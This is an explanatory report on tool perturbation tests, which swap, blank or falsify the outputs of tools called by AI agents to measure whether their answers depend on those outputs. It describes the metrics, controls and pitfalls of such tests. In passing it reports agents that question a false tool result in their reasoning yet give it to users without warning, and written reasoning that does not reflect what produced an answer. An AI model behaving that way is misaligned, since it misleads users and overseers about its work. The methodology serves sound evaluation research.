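# Tool perturbation tests: checking whether an AI model's answers depend on the tools it calls

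## What is a tool perturbation test, and why is a correct answer not enough?

In a tool perturbation test, the tester changes what a tool returns to an AI model, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the model's answer changes. A tool is outside software the model can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that crops images. The aim is to find out whether the answer depends on the tool's output or on what the model learned in training.

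The models in this report are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then produce text in reply to a prompt. A model that works through a task by calling tools, often over many steps, is called an agent. Developers add tools because a model's training ends at some date and its arithmetic is unreliable. When an agent searches before answering, its answer often depends on the results, but it can also receive the results and give the same answer it would have given without them. An observer who sees only the search and the answer can't tell which happened.

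### The tool-calling loop

A language model cannot open a web page or run a calculation by itself, so a surrounding program does it. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the exchange into five steps. The program sends the model a question and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs. The program runs the tool, then sends the model the result (the tool output) together with everything that came before. Finally, the model either answers or makes another tool call, which the program handles in the same way. A trajectory is the whole sequence of reasoning, calls, outputs and final answer on one task.

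*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses the calculation (2 + 3) × 5 as an example. Suppose the program offers the model a calculator. The model writes a call containing the expression, the program computes 25 and adds it to the conversation, and the model, perhaps after further reasoning, answers 25. Almost any current model can do this calculation unaided, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* advises developers against using tools for questions that a model can answer from training alone. The model may have copied the calculator's result or worked out 25 itself, and we can't tell which from the trajectory.

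A tool perturbation test is possible because outside code, not the model, runs the calculator, and whoever controls that code can send back a different result. Sun and colleagues changed the correct result, 25, in three ways, by replacing a digit (21), shifting the magnitude (205) and flipping the sign (−25). A false 21 reaches the model through the same channel and in the same format as a true 25. Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search, are harder to alter. Anthropic runs the search on its own servers and passes the results to the model before the developer sees a response, so an outside tester who wants to change search results has to supply a separate search tool.

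### What a right answer leaves open

Most evaluations grade the final answer, but *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) shows that an agent can answer correctly without opening most of the evidence. The benchmark plants faults in databases and asks agents to find them. In one case, a table serves the previous day's exchange rates, so a revenue dashboard shows $124 million instead of $127 million. Because the researchers planted the fault, they know a path of evidence from the symptom back to the cause, and the tools log which objects the agent opened. On average across seven proprietary models, agents named the right object 48% of the time, and in 18% of those right answers they had opened less than half of the path. In the exchange-rate case, one agent inspects the rates and the payments and traces the link between them, while another reads only the dashboard figure and a build log and guesses.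 Both name the correct table, so grading only the answer gives them equal marks.

The guess can succeed because the model has a prior, meaning the answer it would give without the tool output, based only on its training and the question. When the prior and the tool output agree, accuracy doesn't show which one the model used. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reproduces this kind of problem with artificial puzzles. Each puzzle comes with a cue, and the experimenters control the probability that the cue matches the right answer. They then edit the puzzle so that the right answer changes but the cue does not. A model that takes its answer from the cue can get the original puzzle right and the edited one wrong.

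Counting calls does not help much in determining whether an answer depends on a tool. *PRISM* (2026), a method for reducing the set of tools an agent may use, measures a tool's importance by whether the agent can still finish the task without it, rather than by how often the agent calls it. Call frequency can even be misleading. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), the experimenters replaced search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions, and judging the results useless rarely led agents to stop searching. An agent can therefore make many calls without getting any evidence from them. Conversely, a single call may supply the entire answer.

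Even when a model's written explanation cites a tool call, that call may not have produced the answer. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes agents that keep a ledger of their queries and, before acting, list which calls support the decision and how the evidence bears on it. Such a list would be useful to an auditor, but the model writes the entries, and they may not reflect what led to the decision. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the more general point that the reasoning a model writes before its answer does not necessarily cause that answer.

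A model's reasoning can also suggest that it rejected a tool's output when its answer used that output. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found trajectories in which the model questioned a false tool output, even mentioned the correct value, and then gave the user the false one without a warning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have predicted a different answer.

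### Setting one variable by hand

Accuracy, call counts and explanations all come from observing runs without changing them. A model may make more tool calls and more mistakes on hard questions, so across many runs, tool calls could correlate with wrong answers even if every call helped. An intervention avoids this problem because the tester sets one variable, holds the rest fixed and compares the outcomes.

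Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, draw the situation as a graph for agents that crop and zoom into pictures. The image and question lead to a tool call T, the call leads to an output O, and the answer Y may draw on any of them. It may come straight from the image and question. It may use the content of O. Or the mere act of calling may shift it, as when a zoom raises the model's confidence in a guess it already had. Only the route through O counts as using what the tool returned. To isolate it they borrow the "do" notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which do(O = o) means overriding the output with the value o and cutting the arrows that would normally determine it. For the calculator example, the effect of the output could be written as

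Pr[Y = 25 | do(O = 25)] − Pr[Y = 25 | do(O = 21)]

with the same question and the same call on both sides. These are probabilities because a model usually samples its text, and identical runs can end differently. If the model can do the sum and ignores the calculator, the difference is zero. If it copies whatever comes back, the difference is one.

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a tool output while the rest of the set-up stays fixed. The tester can replace the output with neutral or conflicting content, and the choice limits what the result can prove. Neutral content, such as a blank, noise or unrelated material, contains no answer, while conflicting content supports a specific wrong answer, like the 21.

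Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, hold the prompt, the available actions, the loop and the sampling settings constant and vary only the tool output, which is faithful, misleading or absent. In the absent case, called the no-feedback condition, the agent can still call its tools but receives no task evidence from them. Asking the same question in a plain prompt with no tools would change the instructions as well as the evidence, so a drop in the score could come from either.

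### Needing an output and being moved by it

A model's answer can depend on a tool's output in two ways. The model may need the output to get the answer right, which a tester can check by removing the output and seeing whether accuracy falls. The answer may also change if the output contains something else, which a tester can check by falsifying the output and seeing what the model reports. A model that answers 25 without a calculator doesn't need the calculator's output, but it may well answer 21 when the calculator returns 21.

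Zhang and colleagues ran a small calculator pilot that gives figures for both questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, solved 83% of a set of school mathematics problems with a working calculator, 52% in the no-feedback condition and 14% when the calculator returned misleading results. The 31-point drop from 83% to 52% measures how much the model needed the calculator. The 38-point drop from 52% to 14% is more interesting, because it comes from problems the model got right without the calculator's help but got wrong when the calculator misled it.

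Being good at arithmetic does not stop a model from repeating a tool's false result. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano answered 93.6% of arithmetic problems correctly without a tool. When a code executor returned a falsified number, the model reported that number for 60.2% of the problems it could solve on its own.

If a model loses a correct answer when a tool's output is blanked, the answer was sensitive to that output. But an answer can also be sensitive to an output the model didn't need, so an agent can pass a test that only removes its tools and still repeat a tool's false output. For the same reason, an answer that follows a false output doesn't show that the tool was useful.

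Need also varies with whatever else the agent can reach. *PRISM* builds this into its definition of a tool's necessity:

N(tool | task, S) = Pr[success | S and the tool available] − Pr[success | S available, the tool removed]

Here S is the set of other tools. Giving an agent a second search engine may reduce the necessity of the first to zero, even though neither the agent nor the first engine has changed. Kwok and colleagues faced a similar problem when they checked whether their agents had used the evidence they opened. In a pilot with one model, they replaced the contents of each object on the evidence path with a notice of restricted access when the agent reached it. The agent's diagnosis changed in 2 of the 17 tasks where it had originally been right and had opened enough of the path. In the other 15, the agent may have found the same facts elsewhere, since the masking left other sources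 open, or it may never have relied on the masked objects. The pilot can't distinguish between these explanations. It also lacked repeated unmasked runs, so chance may account for some of the change.

### Where the method comes from

The oldest precedent for tool perturbation tests is brain surgery on animals. In the late eighteenth century, Franz Gall proposed that mental faculties sit in separate regions of the brain and that bumps on the skull reveal them. The French physician Pierre Flourens tested localization by removing parts of animals' brains, as *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts. Animals without a cerebellum lost their coordination and balance. His surgery was crude, but researchers still use the same reasoning. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques, holds that brain activity which changes along with behaviour establishes only a correlation,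 and that confirming a cause means interfering with the region. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* lists compensation among the difficulties of lesion studies, and tool tests share this weakness because an agent that loses one source of evidence may make do with another.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, applied the idea to computer systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition and called it ablation. Engineers had built every component of their systems but could not tell how much each one contributed, so he proposed removing a component and measuring how well the rest of the system worked. For tool-using agents, ablation means removing a tool and measuring the change in task success. *How Evaluation Guides AI Research* (Cohen and Howe, 1988) discusses substitution studies as well as ablation. Substitution is closer to what a tester does when replacing a tool's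 true output with a false one.

Conflicting replacements have a more direct source in research on question answering. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced that answer with a false one. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and sorted the new answers into original, substitute and other. Their memorization ratio divides the share of original answers by the combined share of original and substitute answers. One model, trained on news questions, still gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

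Later studies differed on whether models favor retrieved passages or memory. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) cites one study in which models relied almost exclusively on the passages when retrieval was good, and another in which they relied on memory when they were given coherent evidence on both sides. *MemoReason* (2026) continues this work by replacing familiar names in a document with fictitious ones while keeping the document's structure and the reasoning path intact.

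Lanham and colleagues applied the same treatment to a model's own written reasoning. They cut it short, planted a mistake in it, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots, a neutral replacement. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) explains that if the altered text leads to a different answer, the model was not ignoring the text. How much the reasoning mattered varied widely by task. It changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the reasoning also affected the answers far more than it improved them. Writing it out raised accuracy by about one percentage point, from 42% to 43%, yet only the algebra problems were more sensitive to truncation and planted mistakes.

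Tool tests take the false value from the first of these traditions and the edit in the middle of a run from the second. They also let the agent respond. Unlike a model given a false passage in its prompt, an agent that receives an odd result can search again, rephrase the query or try a different tool, so falsifying one output may change every later call.

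## How is a test designed, and what can its result prove?

The designer of a tool perturbation test decides how much of a run to change, what to replace the tool's output with, and what to measure afterwards. These choices can make the same model look heavily dependent on its tools or almost independent of them, so a score means little unless we know what the tester chose.

### How much of the run to change

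The tester can remove the whole tool. Wang and colleagues did this with their cropping agents by disabling the tool and swapping the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) for one that mentions no tools. The comparison shows whether having the tool raises accuracy, but the instructions change along with the evidence. Many tools perform actions as well as provide information, and *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) separates the two roles by adding a read-only substitute, which shows the agent the same information but performs no action.

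Alternatively, the tester can leave the tool in place and replace every output while the agent runs, as in the no-feedback condition. The final score then includes the agent's reactions to each replacement. Wang and colleagues considered avoiding this by replaying a recorded run with the outputs swapped, but decided against it because the recording would include the reasoning the model wrote between calls. If the first crop showed a red sign and the model wrote that the sign is red, replaying that sentence would tell the model the color even if the crop were now black. Replaying only the crop coordinates would prevent this, but then the model could not look somewhere else when a crop came back wrong.

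The narrowest test replaces a single tool output. The tester keeps everything up to that call fixed and compares what the model does next with and without the replacement. This can show which call mattered, although earlier outputs may already have supplied the same evidence. The timing of the false output also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared agents that received misleading evidence throughout a run with agents that received it early and could still get clean evidence from later calls. They consider persistent misleading evidence the main risk because it keeps redirecting the agent and prevents it from recovering.

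Some "perturbation" studies do not change tool outputs. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) alters the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over, or the description of a tool. Lower agent scores in these tests are evidence about how agents handle bad instructions, and only indirect evidence about whether they rely on what their tools return.

### What to put in place of the output

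The simplest neutral replacement for a tool's output is an empty result or an error message. A blank placeholder keeps more of the original format. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions about tiny details in crowded pictures, such as the lettering on a distant shop sign. In one condition, every crop came back as a black image of the requested size. The model still chose when and where to crop, and only the picture content was missing.

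Models can recognise a blank, however. When Wang and colleagues returned black crops, the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B described one of them as a technical issue and answered from the original picture. Its accuracy on V*, a benchmark about finding small objects in large photographs, fell by 29.3 points with black crops, 62.3 with random noise of the same size, and 60.7 with crops from a random part of the same photograph. Part of each drop comes from runs that reached their limit on tool calls. Testing with blanks alone would have shown about half the effect. For Mini-o3, another cropping model, though, blanks caused a larger drop than random crops did, 74.2 points compared with 64.2.

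Replacement content taken from elsewhere looks more like a real output, but it may contain the answer by accident. In *VisualNeedle*, GPT-5.4 scored 31.2% with real crops, 23.7% with random crops and 14.3% without the crop tool. When Chen and colleagues excluded the region that held the answer from the random crops, the score fell to 10.3%, which suggests that random crops had helped because some of them contained the answer. For text, Zhang and colleagues returned either off-target pages or pages that were on the question's topic but did not support the right answer. The on-topic pages are closer to a real search engine's mistakes.

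A tester can also vary the strength of the change. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies agents that run experiments on the inner workings of a language model. The experiments return lists of numbers, and the testers blended each list with a shuffled copy of itself:

returned result = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent sees the true result, and at α = 1 it sees only the shuffled one. The agent's accuracy should fall as α rises if it relies on its experiments, and stay level if it already knows the answer.

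Conflicting replacements can be plausible, to test whether a model defers to a tool when nothing looks wrong, or absurd, to test whether it notices an obvious error. Yang and colleagues prepared three false answers for every search question. For a question about the chancellor of Germany, the plausible answer was the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, the transplanted one was 11, the right answer to a different question, and the nonexistent one was an invented name, Teslan Fengrave. For dates and numbers, the nonexistent answers were extreme values, such as 54543 for the year 1971. Across 14 models, the agents adopted the plausible values 68.0% of the time, the nonexistent ones 36.9% and the transplanted ones 12.6%. They may have adopted the transplanted values least often because many are the wrong type of answer, such as a number when the question asks for a person.

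When a tool returns a number, the tester can set the size of the error exactly. For each arithmetic problem, Yang and colleagues drew a percentage p and multiplied or divided the true result by 1 + p/100. They drew p between 1 and 100 for plausible errors and between 101 and 10,000 for gross errors. In half the problems they also reversed the sign. With p = 60, a true result of 25 becomes 40 or 15.625, or the negative of either. Agents adopted false results more often when the sign was right, so a test that always reversed the sign would understate how often agents adopt false results.

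False search results are harder to create, because the true answer may remain in a title or web address. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each result to fit the false value and discarded any result that still contained the true one. They also stored the edited versions so the same query returned the same text to every model.

### What to measure

Most studies report the change in accuracy:

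accuracy drop = accuracy with true outputs − accuracy with changed outputs

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, calculate it this way, averaging the second term over light, medium and heavy versions of each change. Xu and colleagues divide the drop by the starting accuracy:

relative drop = 100 × (clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy) / clean accuracy

Absolute and relative drops can rank models differently. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks in everyday software, Hunyuan-3-High fell from 16.0% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 32.0% to 24.1%. Both lost just under eight points, but Hunyuan's relative drop was 48.1% and DeepSeek's was 24.7%. Relative drops are also sensitive to small changes when the starting score is low. Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from the benchmark, so Hunyuan's 16.0% represents four successes, and one more in the clean run would have raised its relative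 drop to more than 58%.

Accuracy misses any change from one wrong answer to another. The answer-change rate includes those changes, and calculating it does not require knowing the right answers:

answer-change rate = questions whose final answer differs between the two runs / all questions

With a conflicting replacement, the tester can also count how often the false value itself comes through:

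adoption rate = runs whose final answer uses the false value / runs in which a tool output showed it

override rate = the adoption rate among questions the model answers correctly without the tool

The denominator excludes runs where the agent never saw the false value, for instance because it did not call the tool. Yang and colleagues count the model as able to answer a question alone if it gets the question right in at least two of three no-tool runs, which filters out some lucky guesses. They do not count a final answer as adoption if it presents both the true and false values without choosing between them.

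In an invented example, a tester asks a model 100 questions, and it answers 60 correctly without the tool. The tester then shows it a false tool result for every question. The model adopts the false result on 50 of the 100 questions, an adoption rate of 50%. Those 50 include 24 of the 60 questions it could answer alone, an override rate of 40%. The other 26 come from the 40 questions it could not answer alone, or 65% of them. Deferring to the tool is reasonable on those questions, since the tool is meant to supply missing answers, but harder to excuse on the 24 the model could answer alone.

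Suppose also that the model gets 90 questions right with true outputs and 40 right with false ones. Between the two runs, 50 answers change to the false value and 8 change from one wrong answer to another. The accuracy drop is 50 points and the answer-change rate is 58%. You can't tell from either figure that the model gave up 24 answers it could have produced by itself.

An agent can react to a bad output without changing its answer, so it helps to record its later calls too. Yang and colleagues divide the average number of calls under false outputs by the average under true ones. A ratio above one suggests that the agent noticed something wrong. In the cropping tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B made 1.1 calls per question with real crops and 6.5 with random ones, while DeepEyes made one call per question in both conditions.

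### When the answer stays the same

Suppose a model answers correctly with a tool's real output and gives the same answer when the tester blanks that output. The model may have ignored the output, or it may have read it, found that it agreed with its prior, and kept its answer. In the second case the test gives a false negative, because the model's prior is enough to produce the correct answer without the output.

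False negatives of this kind could make a benchmark misleading. Replacing the crops with black ones lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 96.9% to 87.4% on V* and from 48.0% to 13.3% on *VisualNeedle*. Someone who tested the model only on V* might conclude that it hardly looks at its crops, when it can answer most of the V* questions without them.

The control is the model's answer to each question without the tool. A neutral replacement for the tool's output is most informative on questions the model gets wrong without the tool and right with it, because the model's prior does not explain the right answer. If blanking the output makes the model wrong again, the output was probably necessary. A conflicting replacement is most informative on questions the model gets right without the tool, because the model already has a right answer that the false value could displace.

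After testing with a blank tool output, a tester can also try a false value. A model that used the output only to confirm an answer it already expected may change its answer when the output contradicts it, even if a blank had no effect. If the answer still doesn't change, the model either ignored the false value or read it and rejected it. Extra tool calls, or a remark in the model's reasoning that the result looks wrong, would suggest that it rejected the value.

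The real output may also have contained nothing useful. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used another model, GPT-4o, to check whether each image crop showed the object the question was about. Replacing a crop that missed the object cannot show whether the model would have used a good one, so researchers should run a check like this before concluding that a model ignores its tools.

### When the answer changes

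A changed answer may mean that the model read the new content, or that strange input disrupted it. If the answer changes to the specific false value, that is good evidence of reading, since a disrupted model would seldom give that value by chance. Out-of-date values are an exception, because a model whose training data ends while Olaf Scholz was chancellor may answer "Scholz" whatever the search results contain. The tester should therefore check how often the model gives the false value when no tool output contains it. This problem affects the override rate less, because that rate includes only questions the model usually answers correctly without the tool.

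Blanks and noise do not point to any particular answer, so a drop in accuracy could come from lost evidence or from disruption. In *VisualNeedle*, eight of the nine models scored lower with black crops than with no crop tool at all. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 8.3% with black crops and 14.3% without the tool. If black crops only withheld evidence, the two scores should be about the same. Most of the gaps are small, the prompts differ, and Chen and colleagues ran the black-crop condition only once per model, but the pattern suggests that black crops do some harm beyond withholding evidence.

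Format-matched replacements reduce this problem by keeping the size, type and layout of a real output. Yang and colleagues also put the true search results through the same rewriting step as the replacements, inserting the right answer, so any oddity the rewriting introduced should appear in both conditions.

The reverse control changes the format and keeps the content. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) renamed the fields in a tool's output, added prefixes to identifiers, or broke the syntax, and then checked the inputs that the model gave to its tools. GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, supplied values that strayed from the task in 18% to 20% of cases under each of the five changes. The rate for broken syntax was about the same as for a harmless change of naming style. The similar rates suggest that format had little to do with most of the errors, and that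 many would have occurred in a second run with unaltered output.

Repeated clean runs measure that background variation. The tester runs the unaltered version at least twice, counts how many answers change on their own, and subtracts:

excess change = change rate between clean and perturbed runs − change rate between two clean runs

Accuracy varies between clean runs, and by different amounts for different models. Over three clean runs of *VisualNeedle*, the standard deviation was 3.2 points for Kimi K2.5 and 0.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A four-point drop would therefore be weak evidence of an effect for Kimi K2.5 and much stronger evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy also varies between perturbed runs. Wang and colleagues ran their random-crop test on Qwen3-VL-4B three times and got accuracies of 38.2%, 46.1% and 42.9%. The model scored 86.4% with real crops, so any of the three runs would lead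 to the same conclusion.

### When accuracy stays flat

A tool can help on some questions and hurt on others, leaving the total score almost unchanged. In the *VisualNeedle* tests, Qwen3-VL-235B, the lowest-scoring of the nine models, answered 26 questions correctly only with the crop tool and 17 correctly only without it. The net gain was nine questions out of 300, or three points, although the tool changed whether the model was right on 43. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* found a more extreme case in a database agent, where removing a tool had no significant overall effect because two large effects cancelled out.

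To detect this, the tester must compare the two conditions question by question and report the changes in each direction. These counts also help show whether a small net gain is real. If the crop tool had no overall effect and each of the 43 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 17 would come up about one time in five, so a single comparison would prove little. But Chen and colleagues ran the comparison three times and found a gain of about three points each time, so the gain is probably real for these 300 questions.

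### Unreliable graders and memorised answers

When answers are free text, testers often use another AI model to grade them, and its errors can run mostly in one direction. Human reviewers rechecked 1,800 *VisualNeedle* answers and agreed with the automatic grading on 96.4%. Of the 64 disagreements, 61 were wrong answers the grader had accepted and 3 were right answers it had rejected. The grader had accepted about 6% of the answers the reviewers considered wrong. This matters most when nearly every answer is wrong, as with black crops, where models scored between 7% and 15%. If the grader was equally lenient there, a good part of those scores is grading error, and blanking the crops has a larger effect than reported.

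Yang and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 200 runs and found 98.5% agreement on whether the agent had adopted the false value. The judge missed 3 of 31 adoptions and had no false positives, so their search adoption rates may be slightly low. Zheng and colleagues avoid judge error by using local tools that always return the same result for the same input, so they can score with fixed rules.

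Memorised answers are harder to rule out, because a model may have seen a public benchmark during training. One solution is to generate new questions whose answers depend on information that only the tool can supply. *ZebraArena* (Zhao, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) does this with logic puzzles in which the solver works out who lives in each house in a row, with which pet, and so on. The puzzles leave out some of the clues, and the model has to get the missing information by querying a program that holds the solution. Until it does, more than one arrangement fits, so the model can only guess.

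Blanking the program's replies in such a puzzle would cleanly test whether the model needs them, because the model has no correct prior answer that could hide that need. A false reply might contradict the visible clues, giving the model a fair chance of catching it. But these puzzles cannot be used to measure an override rate, which requires questions the model can already answer. A tester who wants to measure both need and override must therefore use two sets of questions.

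### What each result allows

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool, and still right when the tester blanks the output | The model did not need the output | Whether it ignored the output or used it to confirm its prior |
| Wrong without the tool, right with the true output, wrong again with a blank | The answer depended on the output, if repeated clean runs are stable | Whether the blank also disrupted the model |
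| The answer moves to the false value | The model took the value from the output, if it rarely gives that value otherwise | Whether it noticed a conflict |
| The answer moves to some third value | The change affected the run, if clean runs vary less | Whether the model read the content or the input confused it |
| The answer survives a false value | The false value did not displace the answer | Whether the model ignored the value or rejected it |
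| The answer survives, but the agent makes more calls | The agent probably reacted to the output | Whether the extra calls protected the answer |
| Accuracy stays flat, and few answers change | The change had little effect on these questions | Whether harder questions would show one |
| Accuracy stays flat, and many more answers change than between clean runs | The output matters on individual questions, and gains and losses cancel | Which questions the tool helps |
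| Accuracy with blanks falls below the no-tool baseline | The blanks may do harm beyond withholding evidence | How much of the harm comes from differences in the prompt |
| High adoption rate, low override rate | The model defers mainly where it has no right answer of its own | Whether it could have checked the output in another way |
| High override rate | False outputs displace answers the model can give alone | Whether more obvious errors would have the same effect |

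## What does taking away a tool or its output show?

Taking a tool away from an agent removes what the tool does, and it can also remove information that the agent has no other reliable way to get. The database agent in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* is an example. It answers questions by writing queries in SQL, a language for retrieving data from databases. Each query must give the exact names of the tables and columns it uses, and the agent's instructions forbid it from looking those names up in the database's catalog. The agent can read a semantic layer, which describes the data in business terms but leaves out the names. It can also call a translator, which turns a request written in those terms into SQL that contains the names. If the agent does worse without the translator, it may have needed the SQL, or only the names in it.

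### Separating what a tool does from what it shows

The researchers told these apart using the read-only substitute mentioned earlier, in this case a lookup. The agent lists business terms, the lookup returns the table and column for each one, and the agent writes the SQL itself.

Let A be the agent's success rate with the translator, S its success rate with the lookup instead, and C its success rate with neither. Ablation measures A − C. Subtracting S and adding it back leaves the total unchanged:

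A − C = A − S + S − C = (A − S) + (S − C)

S − C measures how much seeing the names helps, because both agents write their own SQL but only the first can look up the names. A − S measures how much the translator's operation adds, because both agents can see the names but only the first has the translator.

The equation holds for any substitute, even a useless one, but its two terms have these meanings only if the lookup and the translator reveal the same information. To check this, the researchers counted the column names that appeared before the agent submitted its final query. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 197 questions about databases in Google's BigQuery system, the agent saw an average of 13.6 relevant columns with the translator and 13.7 with the lookup.

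On those questions the agent succeeded 64.8% of the time with the translator and 58.2% with neither tool, averaged over three runs. The ablation effect was therefore 6.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 13.5, which is not statistically significant. With the lookup, the agent succeeded 83.1% of the time:

+6.6 = (64.8 − 83.1) + (83.1 − 58.2) = −18.3 + 24.9

Seeing the names raised the agent's score by 24.9 points, and the translator's operation lowered it by 18.3. Both effects are significant. A developer who saw only the net gain of 6.6 points might conclude that the translator hardly matters, and would miss the much better option of replacing it with a lookup.

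The translator did harm mainly because the agent used calls on it and then wrote the query by hand anyway. The final query built on the translator's SQL in only about 10 of the 197 tasks per run. The translator also could not express every query. One question asked which port in a certain region lay most often within reach of Atlantic storms, and answering it required three tables that the translator could not join. The translator silently dropped one of the filters, and the agent failed in all three runs. With the lookup, the agent got all the names in one call and succeeded every time. A better translator might well help, so the −18.3 applies only to this one.

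The two agents also had different prompts, which could have favored the lookup. To check, the researchers removed the detailed instructions and worked examples from both prompts and reran a smaller set of 135 questions on SQLite, another database system. Success with the translator fell from 80.0% to 76.0%, while success with the lookup stayed at 88.4%, so the detailed prompts had, if anything, helped the translator.

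### Guessing from familiar names

On the SQLite questions, Gemini succeeded 76.8% of the time with neither the translator nor the lookup, only 3.2 points less than with the translator. It could often guess the names, because the business terms closely resemble them. For example, the term for an album's ID corresponds to a column called AlbumId. The databases are also public, so the model may have seen them in training.

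To remove both advantages, the researchers copied the databases and gave every table and column a meaningless code such as t_8e107, leaving the data unchanged. Renaming cut the success rate from 76.8% to 22.2% when the agent had neither the translator nor the lookup, but only from 80.0% to 79.0% when it had the translator. The agent had been guessing most of the names it needed, either from the business terms or from memory. The test can't distinguish between the two, because renaming prevents both.

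Even the 22.2% overstates what the agent could do without seeing the names, because some descriptions in the semantic layer contained sample SQL with the new codes. On 24 tasks where the agent saw none of the codes, it failed in all 72 runs.

| Model and databases | Translator (A) | Lookup (S) | Neither (C) | A − C | A − S | S − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8% | 83.1% | 58.2% | +6.6 | −18.3 | +24.9 |
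| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% | +3.2 | −8.4 | +11.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite renamed | 79.0% | 87.4% | 22.2% | +56.8 | −8.4 | +65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0% | 57.9% | 9.6% | +35.4 | −12.9 | +48.2 |

Renaming raised the ablation effect from 3.2 to 56.8 points, although the translator did the same job as before and its own contribution stayed at −8.4. Renaming only made it harder for the agent to guess what the translator would have shown it. A small ablation effect can therefore mean that the model has a good prior, and a large one can mean that a tool is the agent's only source for some fact. Neither measures how well the tool does its job. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model, shows the same pattern on BigQuery without any renaming. It was much worse at guessing the names, so ablation makes the translator look indispensable, but the lookup still outscored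 the translator by 12.9 points.

### Removing tools that only supply information

Ablation is easier to interpret when a tool only supplies information. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, gave agents 25 software bugs to fix and three such tools, which read the program's logs, the developers' chat and their ticket tracker. GPT-5.3-Codex fixed 8 bugs with all three tools, 9 with only the log reader and 6 with none. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed 9, 9 and 5 in the same three setups. The logs seem to help, but adding the chat and tickets doesn't seem to help further.

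These differences amount to three or four bugs out of 25, though. In the SQL study, about a fifth of the tasks changed outcome between two identical runs, so such small gaps could partly be chance. Iskandar and Gamez also never removed the log reader while keeping the chat and tickets, so we don't know whether an agent without logs could have found the same clues in the chat and tickets.

How much a tool helps also depends on the kind of question. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) compares models with and without tools on several sets of questions. The average gain was largest on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and small or negative on mathematics and on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test. This is roughly what we'd expect if tools help most where the model is least likely to answer correctly without them, since a model can often work out a sum by reasoning but not an obscure fact.

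### Sharing credit among several tools

Removing tools one at a time is misleading when they overlap. If an agent has two search engines and needs only one, each looks useless when removed alone, but removing both makes the agent fail.

Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, addresses this by running the agent with many different sets of tools and dividing the credit using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members. It works as if the tools arrived one by one. Each tool gets credit for the improvement when it arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival. For n tools, the credit for tool i is

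credit(i) = Σ [ |G|! × (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(G with i) − v(G) ]

where the sum runs over every group of tools G that leaves out i. |G| is the number of tools in the group, and v(G) is the value of the agent's response when it has only those tools. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tools in G arrive before i.

With the two search engines, whichever arrives first raises the value from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each arrives first in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of ½. Now suppose a task needs both a search engine and a calculator. Removing either one makes the agent fail, so single removals give each tool a credit of 1, for a total of 2 when the gain is only 1. The Shapley value again gives each tool ½. Its credits always add up to the total gain, which single removals don't guarantee. But it gives the same credits whether two tools can replace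 each other or need each other, and Horovicz notes that the method doesn't measure such interactions.

Testing every combination of eight tools would take 256 runs. *AgentSHAP* cuts this to about 130 by testing every combination that leaves out exactly one tool and only a sample of the others.

The bigger problem is that Horovicz defines the value of a response as its similarity in meaning to the one the agent gives with all its tools, whether or not either is correct. When GPT-4o-mini had to calculate (5 + 6) × 3, the calculator received a credit between 0.74 and 0.98. The model can almost certainly work out 33 without help, so a credit that high shows that removing the calculator changed the response, but is weak evidence that the model needed it. Using the success rate as the value would fix this, but the method would still remove tools outright, so its credit for a tool like the SQL translator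 would again mix what the tool does with what it shows.

### What the tool-calling format costs

Removing a tool also changes the model's instructions, which matters because following the tool-calling format can itself lower accuracy. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by moving from plain reasoning to a working agent in three stages. First, the model had to write in the style of a tool-calling agent but had no tool. Next, it could call a tool that returned a stub with no useful content. Finally, it could call the real tool.

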